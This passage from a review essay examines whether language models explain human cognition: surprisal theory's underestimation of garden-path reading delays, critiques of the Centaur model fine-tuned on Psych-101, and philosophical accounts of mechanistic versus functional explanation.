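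The missing process may be reanalysis, in which readers who have dropped the correct structure of a garden-path sentence rebuild it. Sentences with a grammatical error, such as "Whenever the nurse calls, the doctors stops working immediately", have no correct structure to find, and they delayed readers by only 57 milliseconds. But Huang and colleagues also suggest that readers may have dismissed "stops" as a typing error. The extra time readers spent on garden-path sentences did not always lead them to the right interpretation. After garden-path sentences like the first example, participants answered questions such as "Did the girl feed the lamb?" correctly only 44% of the time.

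The predicted reading delay depends on GPT-2's probabilities and on the rule that converts them into time, and either could be wrong. People's expectations may differ from GPT-2's, or predictability may account for only part of the difficulty. Huang and colleagues accept that their data are consistent with both possibilities. Their result refutes the claim that GPT-2's probabilities explain the whole delay, but it doesn't show what else is needed.

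### Larger models, worse predictions

If the probabilities are the problem, a better language model may not fix it. Until about 2020, models that predicted text more accurately also predicted reading times better. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, found the opposite in 17 newer models from three families, with between 124 million and 66 billion weights. Within each family, every increase in size made the fit to reading times worse.

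Oh and Schuler then looked for the words responsible and found that the larger a model was, the more it underestimated the time people spend on nouns and adjectives, especially names. Their explanation is that large models learn so much from their training text that they assign high probabilities to words few readers would expect. Oh (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, attributed the decline mainly to the amount of training text. Most models predicted reading times best after about two billion tokens, and Meta trained Llama 2 on a thousand times as many.

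Later studies mostly confirmed the trend. Cotterell cites work that found it in four model families and four collections of reading times, and in brain-imaging data. A 2025 study still found the trend after removing the test passages from the training text, so it was not simply the result of models memorising those passages. But also in 2025, Kuribayashi and colleagues reported that the middle layers of large models still match reading times well. The divergence from human reading times may therefore arise in the later layers.

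This is a kind of error analysis, and it produced the useful diagnosis that people's expectations reflect much less text than a large model's do. But the researchers traced the error to groups of words and to the training data, not to a network component they could replace. The diagnosis also doesn't explain garden paths, since readers don't need specialised knowledge to predict a word like "remained".

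### Time spent going back

In the experiment with 2,000 people, each word disappeared when the next one appeared, so participants could not reread. In *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 368 people as they read whole sentences. They compared the results with 409 sets of surprisal estimates from six families of language models with up to 12 billion weights. For each word, they separated the times when readers moved on from the times when readers went back to an earlier word.

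The table shows the average effect of ambiguity across the three constructions, at the word after the one that resolves it.

| Effect of ambiguity | Readers | Closest model prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Extra time on the word, when readers then moved forward | 16 ms | 12 ms |
| Increase in how often readers went back | 102% | 21% |
| Extra time before moving past the word, when readers went back | 584 ms | 29 ms |

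When people kept reading forward, surprisal predicted the delay fairly well, except in the construction with "fed", where the delay was 33 milliseconds and GPT-2 predicted 11. Every model greatly underestimated how often people went back and how long they spent rereading. Larger models and those with more training did worse because they predicted smaller garden-path effects.

Timkey and colleagues also checked whether a curve would convert surprisal to reading time better than a straight line. They took words from ordinary and garden-path sentences that GPT-2 gave the same surprisal, between 12 and 15 bits. When readers went back to earlier words, they took an average of 802 milliseconds to get past the following word in ordinary sentences and 1,840 milliseconds in garden paths. No curve can give two different times for the same surprisal, so the conversion rule cannot be the only problem.

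These results show when the missing time occurs, which the key-press experiment could not, but they don't identify the process responsible. Timkey and colleagues list several candidates: two interpretations may conflict, readers may fail to retrieve an earlier word from memory, or they may have stopped considering the correct structure.

Timkey, Dillon and Linzen tested the last of these using networks that predict a sentence's structure as well as its words. Such a network predicts the next word from explicit parses, which are analyses of the sentence's grammar so far. The researchers could therefore limit how many parses it kept, from one to 1,000, which they could not do with GPT-2. If people hold only a few parses in mind, a network with the same limit should assign "remained" a lower probability.

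Limiting the number of parses increased the predicted delays, except when the limit was one parse, which made the analyses too poor to be useful. But the predicted delays were still far too small, and they stayed too small even when the researchers removed every correct parse, leaving only parses in which the girl is feeding the lamb. "Remained" is ungrammatical under that reading, yet the networks gave it too high a probability.

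The explicit parses let the researchers rule out one cause and narrow the source of the error to the probability of a word given a parse. That probability comes from the neural part of the model, which is opaque, so they could not trace the error further in the same way.

### Could a different language model fit?

None of these studies rules out that people's expectations differ from those of every model so far. Arehalli, Dillon and Linzen (2022), in *Syntactic Surprisal From Neural Models Predicts, But Underestimates, Human Processing Difficulty*, tried to bring models' expectations closer to people's by giving more weight to expectations about grammar. The predicted reading delays grew but were still much smaller than the real ones.

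Yoshida and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 directly on the reading times. Before fine-tuning, the smallest version of GPT-2 accounted for between 7% and 19% of the delay at the word after "remained", depending on the construction. Afterwards it accounted for between 73% and 83%, on sentences whose critical words were not in the fine-tuning data. It also predicted reading times for ordinary text better. Training on one type of garden path improved its predictions for the others, so it had not just learned a separate correction for each.

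This shows that some set of probabilities can explain most of the garden-path effect, which weakens the argument that surprisal theory must be false. But it makes the theory harder to test, because almost any failure could be due to the language model rather than the theory.

Cotterell argues that this is true in principle as well as in practice. Suppose three words could come next, and reading them takes 1, 2 and 3 units of effort. If a language model gives them probabilities of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, their surprisals are about 0.8, 1.8 and 2.8 bits. Each surprisal is 0.2 below the effort, and the theory allows a constant difference in each context, so the fit is perfect. Probabilities can be chosen in the same way to fit almost any pattern of difficulty. Surprisal theory therefore predicts nothing until someone specifies which probabilities to use and justifies the choice without relying on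 the reading times.

Cotterell writes that for about twenty years, researchers mostly assumed that the right probabilities were those of written text. This assumption made the theory testable, because better models of text should then predict reading times better. The findings on model size count against it. Cotterell proposes instead deriving the probabilities from independent facts about readers, such as limits on their memory.

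The retrained GPT-2 doesn't meet this standard. It also became worse at predicting text. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 53 to 80 on one collection of stories. Its new probabilities may be closer to what people expect, or they may just encode reading times. Asking people to guess the next word wouldn't show which, because their guesses can't be used to estimate the low probabilities involved.

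### The case for modelling the process

Nair and Phillips (2026) argue in *Across the Levels of Analysis* that psycholinguists have been in this position before. In the 1960s, linguists described passive and negative sentences as the result of transformations, grammatical operations that turn one structure into another. The derivational theory of complexity predicted that sentences needing more transformations would be harder to process, so "The lamb was not fed by the girl" should be harder than "The girl fed the lamb". The theory produced some lasting results about which constructions are harder, but it failed in enough cases that psycholinguists now cite it as a cautionary tale.

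Nair and Phillips see surprisal theory as a return to the same idea with much better tools. Like the earlier theory, it links one overall measure of difficulty to one overall measure of language. They argue that in the decades between the two theories, psycholinguists made progress by studying what happens at each step of comprehension, often with small, interpretable models. They want researchers to build predictability into these models rather than replace them with it.

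One of Nair and Phillips's examples involves reversed roles. "Served" is a likely continuation of "which customer the waitress" but not of "which waitress the customer", although the words are the same. Experiments suggest that when people predict a verb, they take time to use this information about who did what. Nair and Phillips cite a 2024 study by Lee and colleagues in which language models did not reproduce the human pattern. Surprisal assigns each word a single number, so it can't show that readers use one kind of information earlier than another.

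Brain recordings raise a similar problem. The N400 is an electrical response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word and is larger when the word is unexpected. The P600 comes later, and researchers have linked it to detecting errors or to difficulty fitting a word into the sentence. Nair and Phillips cite work by Krieger and colleagues (2025) on the limits of surprisal as an explanation of these responses. A language model's probability combines how strongly a word is associated with the topic and how much the context leads people to expect it, so researchers can't tell from the probability alone which of the two a brain response reflects.

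Timkey and colleagues describe another study that recorded brain activity and eye movements together. Words that made no sense at the end of a sentence always produced an N400, but a large P600 appeared only when readers looked back at earlier words. This fits the idea that rereading involves a separate process, though nobody has run the same test on Timkey and colleagues' garden-path sentences.

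### How the explicit rivals compare

Models of memory retrieval predict that readers should take longer at "followed" in "The bus driver that the kids followed" than in "The bus driver that followed the kids", because in the first they have to retrieve "the bus driver" from earlier in the sentence. Surprisal theory predicts the opposite, because after "the kids" the reader already expects a verb. The extra training that worked for garden paths was much less successful on sentences like the first. Even the best of Yoshida and colleagues' retrained models accounted for only 22% of the delay at the verb.

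The evidence for the memory account is mixed. In the key-press experiment, people slowed down at the verb, but Huang and colleagues warn that the delay could have carried over from "the kids". In the eye-tracking study, readers looked back more often at "the" and "kids", and slightly less often at "followed". This pattern fits a surprise at the start of the clause better than a retrieval problem at its end, although surprisal again underestimated how often people looked back. The memory account at least predicts where the difficulty should occur, so critics can tell which assumption to question.

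Predictive coding offers another explicit account. In this theory of the brain, higher levels of processing predict activity at lower levels, and the prediction errors correct the higher levels. *A predictive coding model of the N400* (Nour Eddine, Brothers and colleagues, 2024) explains the N400 as an error in predicting a word and its meaning. *A predictive coding model for online sentence processing* (Ohams, Nair and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to naturally occurring text. Nair, a co-author of that study, and Phillips report that the model predicts reading times about as well as language models of similar size.

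If so, researchers can use a model with interpretable parts without losing accuracy, at least at this scale. The model's internal measures correspond to proposed steps in comprehension, so a mismatch with human reading can count against a particular step. But this result concerns ordinary text, where simple properties such as word length already explain a lot. It doesn't show that the model would do better on garden-path sentences.

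Supporters of surprisal theory reply that Hale and Levy offered it at Marr's top level, as an account of the problem readers solve rather than the steps they take. Yoshida and colleagues note that, on this view, surprisal and reanalysis could both be correct, with surprisal describing the problem and reanalysis forming part of the procedure. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), whose defence of language models in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* prompted Nair and Phillips's commentary, agree that researchers must state which level they are trying to explain.

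The reply answers the charge that surprisal theory leaves out the mechanism, but it doesn't answer Cotterell's objection. Even if the theory describes only the problem, its supporters have to state whose expectations it describes and how to measure them without using the reading times. Yoshida and colleagues suggest that supporters could instead commit to a claim about the procedure, for example that readers actually represent competing structures in parallel. Evidence from the brain could then count against the theory, but the theory would no longer be compatible with reanalysis.

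Timkey, Dillon and Linzen outline a model that would combine the two approaches. Surprisal would determine how long each word ordinarily takes to read, and a sudden rise in surprisal would signal that the reader's current interpretation had failed. A separate process would then repair the interpretation. A language model could supply the first two parts, but the repair process, which seems to account for most of the reading time that surprisal doesn't predict, would need its own theory.

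## Does predicting human behaviour well amount to explaining it?

Most of the language models in the reading studies were trained only on text, and they predicted garden-path delays badly. Centaur was also trained on records of human choices, and it predicts such choices better than almost every explicit model researchers have compared it with. Cognitive scientists still disagree about whether it explains any of them.

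### How Centaur was made

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) started with Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight language model from Meta. They assembled Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. The experiments include slot-machine tasks, gambles, memory tests, category learning and planning. They wrote out each participant's whole session as a single English text.

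They left Llama's weights unchanged and added small sets of new ones, called low-rank adapters. A layer multiplies its input by a large grid of numbers, and an adapter adds to that grid the product of two much thinner ones. For a layer with 8,192 inputs and outputs, the full grid has about 67 million numbers and the adapter about 131,000. In total, the adapters had 0.15% as many weights as Llama. The training algorithm adjusted the adapters to make the participants' actual responses, but not the rest of the text, more probable. Training took about five days on one graphics processor.

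For comparison, Binz and colleagues chose 14 cognitive and statistical models that together covered most of the experiments. The models included reinforcement learning models such as the Rescorla-Wagner learner, a version of prospect theory (in which losses weigh more than equal gains), and the generalized context model, which classifies a new object by its similarity to remembered ones.

### New participants, stories and tasks

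Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the other 10%. They also tested it on experiments that were not in Psych-101. The table shows the average negative log-likelihood per response, where lower is better.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Explicit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
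| New task structure | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| New domain (logical reasoning) | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

A score of 0.44 is what a model would get by giving every response a probability of about 0.64, and a score of 0.56 corresponds to about 0.57. Centaur beat the explicit models in all but one experiment. Llama, without training on Psych-101, came within 0.02 of models that psychologists had designed for these tasks.

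The test with a new cover story used the two-step task. In the usual version, a participant picks one of two spaceships, each of which flies to its own planet on 70% of trips and to the other ship's planet on 30%. The participant then picks one of two aliens there, who may give them treasure. A "model-free" learner simply repeats a choice that led to treasure, while a "model-based" learner also considers where each ship usually goes. If a participant finds treasure after a ship makes one of its rarer trips, a model-based learner would pick the other ship next, because it reaches that planet more often. Psych-101 included the spaceship version, and Centaur also predicted choices well in a version about magic carpets.

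The new task structure was a slot-machine game with three options. Psych-101 had games with two options and with more than three, but none with exactly three. The explicit model scored 0.98, little better than the 1.10 for random guessing. But Binz and colleagues had carried over its parameters from a two-option game, so the result shows only that the fitted model transferred badly. It might still describe these choices if fitted to them. They had no explicit model to compare with Centaur on logical reasoning, because no experiment in Psych-101 was similar enough to fit one. They also tested Centaur on six other kinds of experiment, including moral dilemmas and economic games. It scored better than Llama on all six, though on one, a long sequence of decisions, the difference could easily have been due to chance.

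Centaur's probabilities also predicted how long people took to respond. According to Hick's law, people respond more slowly when they are less certain which option to choose. Binz and colleagues measured the uncertainty in each model's predicted probabilities and found that Centaur's accounted for 87% of the variance in response times, compared with 77% for the explicit models and 75% for Llama. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, object that the result adds little because the uncertainty comes from the same probabilities that Centaur learned by fitting choices. The result does add something, because better choice probabilities need not have predicted response times better, but it doesn't include any claim about how long a mental step takes.

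### The comparison with brain activity

Binz and colleagues then compared Centaur's internal activity with brain scans of 94 people doing the two-step task. For each person and brain region, they fitted a regression that predicted the region's activity from Centaur's, and tested it on held-out scans. Centaur's activity predicted the scans better than Llama's did, with a correlation that peaked at about 0.37.

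The predictions were most accurate for the left motor cortex, which controls the right hand that participants used to press the buttons. Binz and colleagues suggest that this result may reflect how well Centaur predicts choices. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, think the same caution applies to the whole analysis. The task influences both the brain and the network, so a regression can find a relationship between them even if they do the task in different ways.

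A second analysis used scans of five people who each read 1,000 six-word sentences. The extra training raised the correlation by 0.007 (95% confidence interval 0.0002 to 0.013), and the difference was not significant at any single layer. Binz and colleagues ran this analysis mainly to check that training on choices had not made the network a worse match for the brain on unrelated tasks. The result is reassuring on that point, but it is very weak evidence that such training makes a language model more brain-like in general.

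The claims made for Centaur became more modest between the preprint and the published paper. In the first preprint, *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) called the model the "first real candidate for a unified model of human cognition". In *Nature*, they concluded that searching for general models in data was a promising direction, and that the next step was to translate Centaur into a unified theory.

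### How much of the fit comes from the task?

Centaur reads all of a person's earlier choices before predicting the next one. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu tested how much it relies on this record by separating it from the task description. In some tasks, Centaur still predicted better than the explicit models when they removed the task description. In others, it predicted worse than those models when they removed the earlier choices. Xie and Zhu conclude that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns in the order of people's choices.

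Binz and colleagues had found something similar in two experiments, one on gambles and one on choices between smaller rewards now and larger rewards later. They estimated a noise ceiling, the best score that seems possible given how inconsistently people answer the same question. Centaur scored well above this ceiling when the researchers gave it the whole session, because standard estimates of the ceiling ignore patterns across questions. When they gave it each question on its own, Centaur only matched the explicit models, at about half the ceiling.

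Using earlier choices is legitimate, since people do have habits. But the explicit models had no comparable way of adjusting to the individual, because Binz and colleagues fitted one set of parameters to everyone in an experiment. Suppose half of the participants accept 90% of gambles and the other half accept 10%. A model with the same parameters for everyone can do no better than predict a 50% chance of acceptance, which scores 0.69 per choice. A model that uses the first few choices to identify which group a participant belongs to can score about 0.33, even if it uses no information about the gambles. Psychologists usually fit such models to each participant separately. Binz and colleagues did so later in the paper for one experiment, where an explicit model they had improved with Centaur's help fitted as well as Centaur.

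In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) altered the text in three ways for the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. In one task, participants learn which trees grow well in which garden by accepting or rejecting each tree and seeing how many points they get.

In the instruction-free condition, Liu and Ding deleted the instructions but kept the record of the session. Centaur still beat the explicit models on all four tasks. This is not very surprising, because the task can largely be inferred from a record of trees, key presses and points.

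In the misleading condition, Liu and Ding replaced the instructions with an order to choose J every time, regardless of the other text. A model that followed this order would have predicted J throughout and fitted the human choices badly. Centaur mostly didn't follow it, and again beat the explicit models on all four tasks. They take this as evidence that Centaur doesn't understand instructions. Another explanation is that Centaur learned to predict what people did, and the people in the record pressed other keys. Either way, the result counts against using Centaur to try out new experiments, because real participants given that order would mostly press J.

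The context-free condition left only the keys that participants had pressed in the text. Centaur still beat the explicit models on two of the four tasks. No account of trees or points can explain this, because the text no longer mentioned them. But these were the tasks on which Centaur had done best, so the explicit models may have been unusually poor there.

Centaur did better with the original text than in any of the three altered conditions, so it uses some information about the task. Researchers could try to make it use more by adding experiments in which small changes to the instructions change what people do. They could also make the comparison with the explicit models fairer by fitting those models to individuals.

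### Predicting a choice and producing a session

Scientists who want a model to stand in for participants need one that can complete a whole session on its own. The repeating model in Palminteri and colleagues' demonstration fitted the choices well but could not do this.

Suppose one of two slot machines pays out more often for the first 50 plays, and the other does after that. A person chooses the first machine 54 times, notices that it is paying less often, and chooses the other for the remaining 46 plays. A rule that repeats the last choice with a probability of 0.95 would assign that probability to 98 of the 99 choices after the first, and 0.05 to the one switch. Its average negative log-likelihood is about 0.08, compared with 0.69 for a coin flip. If the rule generated its own choices, it would switch about once every 20 plays, whatever the payouts. It scored well as a predictor because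 each prediction started from the person's actual previous choice, including the first choice after the switch.

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested both prediction and simulation by Centaur on this task. For prediction, they gave Centaur the choices of a simulated Rescorla-Wagner learner. For simulation, they let Centaur make its own choices, and after each one they added the choice and whether it was rewarded to the text Centaur saw before choosing again.

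Centaur predicted the learner's choices better than Llama did, but when it played on its own, it adapted only weakly to the change in payouts. In some runs it chose one machine early and stayed with it, while in others it chose each machine about half the time, as if at random. Llama predicted less well but adapted more like the learner. These results fit Xie and Zhu's finding that Centaur relies heavily on earlier choices. However, Meta had further trained this version of Llama to follow instructions, so Psych-101 may not account for the whole difference. The learner was also a simulation rather than a person, although other studies have found that people adapt within several plays.

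The next test used real data from the horizon task, in which participants make four choices dictated by the experimenter and then either one or six free choices. People explore more when they have six choices left, because they can still use what they learn. Binz and colleagues had run Centaur on its own in this task and reported that it earned about as much as people did (54.1 points on average, compared with 52.8) and explored uncertain options to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues instead counted how often Centaur chose the better machine. They found that the number of choices left had no effect on this, and that Centaur did not improve over the six choices the way people do. Some of the disagreement may arise because average scores can match even when the patterns of choices behind them differ, but the two findings on exploration are hard to reconcile.

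The third test was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in Centaur's training data. Participants sort cards by colour, shape or number, and must work out from feedback which rule applies and when it has changed. Centaur kept to old rules and abandoned correct ones much more often than people did. An explicit model with four parameters did better than Centaur at both prediction and simulation. However, the researchers had fitted that model to other participants doing the same test, an advantage Centaur lacked.

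Namazova and colleagues would accept an opaque model such as Centaur as a stand-in for participants if it behaved as people do. They point out that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is useful even though it doesn't model how proteins fold. They suggest building mechanistic constraints into models like Centaur and developing standard tests of the behaviour they generate. Training that scores whole sessions as well as single choices might also help.

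### Abilities that people lack

Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025) argue in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that nobody has put Centaur through severe tests, meaning tests it would probably fail if it worked differently from people. Psychologists usually design an experiment around a particular effect, such as the tendency to remember the first and last items on a list better than those in the middle. A score averaged over every response can be high even if the model misses the effect, just as the repetition rule missed the change in payouts.

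Bowers and colleagues tested Centaur with simple changes to experiments and absurd instructions, and it behaved in ways that no person would. In a test of short-term memory, it could recall up to 256 digits, according to a news report quoted in ArnoldIT's *the human mind in software it is alive* (2025). People usually manage about seven. O'Grady (2025), writing for *Science*, also reported superhuman reaction times.

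The way language models work explains the memory result. Llama can refer back to anything in the text it is given, and Psych-101 contains sessions of up to about 32,000 tokens. Nothing in the network makes the hundredth digit harder to retrieve than the fifth. Centaur could learn to fail after about seven digits only by training on records of people failing.

If researchers added such records to its training data, Centaur's digit span would probably become more human, but it would stop at seven because the people in the data did. An explicit model with a limited memory store predicts that people will fail on long lists before anyone has run the experiment. It also predicts that holding digits in mind will make people worse at other tasks that use the same store. If it doesn't, something is wrong with the assumption about the store.

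*Psych-201*, a collaborative extension of Psych-101, is under construction. Binz and colleagues note that Psych-101 contains mostly experiments on learning and decision-making, mostly with participants from rich Western countries, and only experiments that can be expressed in text. They also want to add each participant's age, personality and background. Federico Adolfi, a computational cognitive scientist whom ArnoldIT quotes, called 160 experiments "a grain of sand in the infinite pool of cognition". A larger collection would partly address his criticism.

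Orr and colleagues object that the participants saw colours and shapes on a screen, while Centaur read a description of them. New experiments could settle whether people behave the same way when given the text version, but nobody has run them. Orr and colleagues also note that the explicit models compared with Centaur did not include any built in cognitive architectures such as Soar and ACT-R.

### Objections that a better fit would not answer

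Even if a successor to Centaur passed all these tests, Bowers and colleagues would ask what psychologists had learned from it, because they think a successful prediction is not an explanation.

Orr and colleagues support this view by arguing that a theory of cognition has to rule some things out. No serious theory allows people to remember long lists better than short ones, or memories to become easier to retrieve as time passes. But if researchers trained Llama on data from imaginary people with these traits, it would probably learn to predict them just as well. Its success with real people therefore does little to explain why people are as they are.

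Binz and colleagues did report one case in which Centaur failed to fit non-human behaviour. In an experiment where participants had to guess the moves of either a person or an artificial agent, Centaur predicted the person's moves correctly 64% of the time and the agent's only 35%. Human participants had also done better at guessing a person's moves, and this similarity shows that the trained model has human-like biases. But the experiment doesn't test Orr and colleagues' argument, which is about what the same method could have learned from different data.

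They also ask what scientists would have concluded if Centaur had predicted no better than chance. The fault could have been in the training data, the method of adjusting the weights, the design of the network or any of its 70 billion weights, and none of these is a claim about the mind. They say that Centaur "isn't even wrong", a phrase from the physicist Wolfgang Pauli. Brown and VanLehn, by contrast, could ask which assumption about children's impasses was at fault when their theory of subtraction failed to generate most of the recorded bugs.

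They exaggerate a little when they add that the model has about 7,000 weights for every choice in the data, because Binz and colleagues adjusted only the adapters, about ten weights per choice. But the main objection would apply even to a model with very few weights if none of them stood for anything in the mind.

Some of the dispute is about the standard for a unified theory. In 1990 Allen Newell, one of the creators of Soar, set out twelve criteria for a theory of the whole mind. Binz and colleagues claimed in their supplementary material that Centaur is the first model to meet most of them. Orr and colleagues assessed Centaur against each one and disagreed with that claim.

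| Newell's criterion | Orr and colleagues' verdict on Centaur |
|---|---|
| Behaves flexibly in almost any environment | No |
| Operates in real time | Unspecified |
| Behaves rationally and adaptively | Unspecified |
| Uses vast amounts of knowledge | Yes |
| Copes with errors and the unexpected | Yes, but hard to judge |
| Integrates diverse knowledge | Maybe |
| Uses natural language | Yes |
| Has self-awareness and a sense of self | No |
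| Learns from its environment | Not in the usual sense |
| Acquires abilities through development | Unknown |
| Arises through evolution | Unknown |
| Could be realised in the brain | No |

Whether Centaur meets the criteria depends largely on whether they apply to the trained model or to the process that produced it. Orr and colleagues accept that a network like Llama can learn almost anything during training, but Centaur's weights no longer change. A defender could reply that Centaur still responds to new outcomes during a session, because they become part of the text it reads. Orr and colleagues don't count this as learning. More data would not settle this disagreement, because it is about what learning is.

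Da Pelo and colleagues tried to measure the gap between fit and mechanism. They scored Centaur from 0 to 1 on the two-step task, giving it 0.96 for matching human performance, 0.37 for generality and 0.17 for structure, meaning how closely its workings match those proposed by theories of human learning. Structure counts for half of the overall score and the other two for a quarter each, which gives 0.42. When the researchers varied the weights by 30%, the overall score stayed between 0.32 and 0.51.

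Da Pelo and colleagues also tried to show that Centaur's fit is not unusual. They gave five general-purpose language models a file about the two-step task and estimated how well each predicted 300 human choices. The best, Llama 4 Maverick, scored 0.54, close to Centaur's 0.51 and better than the explicit model's 0.61. But the file listed where each spaceship would go on the current trial and which aliens would hand over treasure, which no participant could have known. When they removed the information about the current trial's rewards, Maverick's score rose to 0.67 and GPT-5.1's to 0.69, about the same as guessing. They acknowledge that the fit depended heavily on this information and that they estimated the probabilities differently from Binz and colleagues. The experiment therefore doesn't show that general-purpose language models can match Centaur.

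Their brain-imaging comparison has a similar weakness. They asked language models to write down activity levels for 14 brain regions after each choice, and the answers correlated with real scans at up to 0.93. But the prompt included an example of a typical pattern, and some regions are always more active than others in this task, so a model could do well by repeating the example. This is a good reason not to read too much into correlations across regions. But Binz and colleagues predicted how each region's activity varied from one moment to the next, which a model could not do by repeating a fixed pattern.

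The low score for structure is more relevant to whether Centaur explains anything, but it too rests on an assumption. Da Pelo and colleagues gave Centaur no credit for model-based planning because they judged that it has no explicit representation of how likely each ship is to reach each planet. They inferred this from the network's general design and did not look for such a representation inside it. Centaur may combine the routes and rewards much as a model-based learner does, or it may rely on habitual patterns in the order of people's choices. Both could produce the same fit, so researchers would have to examine the network's internal computations to find out which it does.

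## What must a model do to count as an explanation?

Da Pelo and colleagues gave structure half the weight in their score, and so took a side in an old philosophical dispute over whether a model must work like a mind to explain one. Most of the competing accounts of explanation predate language models, and they lead to different verdicts on Centaur, which is accurate but opaque, and on the Rescorla-Wagner learner, which is explicit but usually less accurate.

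### Models whose parts match real parts

*When mechanistic models explain* (Craver, 2006) distinguishes models that explain from what Craver calls phenomenal models, which only reproduce what a system does. It uses the example of Ptolemy, who in the second century predicted where the planets would appear by assuming that they moved on circles whose centres moved on other circles. His predictions were good, but the planets don't move that way. Similarly, a barometer predicts sunny weather without explaining it, and aslide rule can be used to multiply but doesn't explain how most people multiply.

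Craver thinks a model explains when it describes the mechanism, meaning the system's parts, what they do, and how their organisation produces the behaviour. In *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, Kaplan and Craver (2011) turned this into a requirement called model-to-mechanism mapping (3M). *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) quotes it in full. The model's variables must correspond to components, activities or other features of the real mechanism, and the dependencies among the variables must correspond to causal relations among those components.

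Craver's main example of a model that fails to explain is an explicit one. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the action potential, the electrical pulse that nerve cells produce when their membranes briefly let sodium and potassium ions through. In the equations, the flow of sodium depends on m³h, which one can read as the probability that sodium can pass. For that to happen, three particles must be in place, and each is in place with probability m. A fourth must not be blocking the way, which has probability h. If m is 0.9 and h is 0.5, the probability is 0.9³ × 0.5, or about 0.36.

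Hodgkin and Huxley had such particles in mind, but they wrote that the success of their equations was "no evidence in favour of the mechanism", because very different equations could have fitted the data equally well. Between 1965 and 1973, prominent scientists at Biophysical Society meetings would ask anyone who said "channel" to declare that the word had no mechanistic implications. Biochemists later isolated the channels, which are proteins in the membrane. In Craver's view, only the discovery of how these proteins work turned a description of the action potential into an explanation.

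Craver calls a model "how-possibly" if it describes parts that might produce the behaviour, and "how-actually" if it describes the parts that do. He defends the distinction as useful in practice because someone who knows the mechanism can tell when a familiar pattern will fail. He cites Daniel Povinelli's experiments, in which chimpanzees used a stick to push a peanut out of a clear tube. When Povinelli added a trap to the floor of the tube, three of seven chimpanzees learned to avoid it by inserting the stick at the end farther from the peanut. They kept following this rule after he turned the tube over, even though the trap was now on top and had no effect.

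By this standard, Centaur doesn't explain human choices, however well it fits them, unless someone shows that its parts correspond to parts of the mechanism in people. The Rescorla-Wagner learner starts out as a how-possibly model, and being easy to read doesn't make it an explanation. But in 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague described how dopamine neurons in monkeys fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when an expected reward fails to arrive, much like the model's prediction error. That supports one term of the model but doesn't show whether the others correspond to parts of the mechanism.

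Mechanists don't have to reject every opaque model, since a network's parts could match the brain's even if nobody could follow what they do. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, argue that some neural networks already count as mechanistic models. They propose a looser requirement, 3M++, which Suzuki and Sugawara (2026), in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, apply to language models. Under 3M++, a model must take the same kind of input as the person or animal, perform the task and predict the pattern of behaviour. Researchers must also be able to convert its internal activity into brain activity the way they convert one individual's brain activity into another's. Two monkeys don't have matching neurons, so researchers typically predict the activity of each neuron in one monkey from a weighted sum of the activity of many neurons in the other,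 and they can do the same with a network's units.

Networks trained to recognise objects in photographs do well on both counts. Their lower layers best predict activity in V1, an early visual area of the brain, and their higher layers best predict activity in the inferotemporal cortex, a later one. Suzuki and Sugawara conclude that language models don't yet meet the requirement. The models mispredict reading times, and most learn from at least a thousand times as many words as a child hears. Schrimpf and colleagues found in 2021 that language models could predict much of the brain's response to sentences, but Feghhi and colleagues argued in 2024 that simple properties, such as sentence length and word position, account for much of that success. Neuroscientists also disagree about how to define the basic language areas, so there is no accepted sequence of stages for a network's layers to match.

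### Dividing an ability into simpler ones

Many psychologists explain behaviour without mentioning the brain. The best-known philosophical defence of this practice is Cummins's *Functional Analysis* (1975). In *Analysis and Subsumption in the Behaviorism of Hull*, Cummins argues that psychology mainly has to explain capacities, such as the ability to subtract, and that laws are ill-suited to explaining them. In *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"*, he rejects the older view that scientists explain an event by deducing it from laws of nature and some initial conditions. It is close to a law that readers slow down at "remained" in a garden-path sentence, and psychologists want to explain why this regularity holds.

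A functional analysis divides a capacity into simpler ones and shows how they combine to produce it. Brown and Burton's model does this for subtraction by dividing it into steps such as borrowing, none of which requires the ability to subtract large numbers.

An explicit model can explain a capacity even if it is less accurate than an opaque model that only reproduces it, provided that people really have the simpler capacities the explicit model describes. For example, a psychologist could use Centaur to predict people's choices between slot machines and still not know how people make those choices, or how Centaur predicts them.

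Craver objects that Cummins sometimes writes as if any sequence of steps from input to output would count as an explanation. Two analyses of subtraction that produced the same answers would then both qualify, even if a child used only one of them. The philosopher Daniel Weiskopf accepts the distinction between how-possibly and how-actually models, but denies that psychological models have to describe mechanisms. In *Modeling and the autonomy of psychology* (2014), he points out that mechanistic explanations, unlike psychological models, depend on where the parts are, since moving a part can stop a machine from working. Alan Baddeley's model of working memory, for example, has separate components for speech sounds and for images, but their positions in the diagram needn't correspond to positions in the brain. In *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*, Weiskopf adds that nobody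 can tell whether a model is how-possibly or how-actually just by inspecting it.

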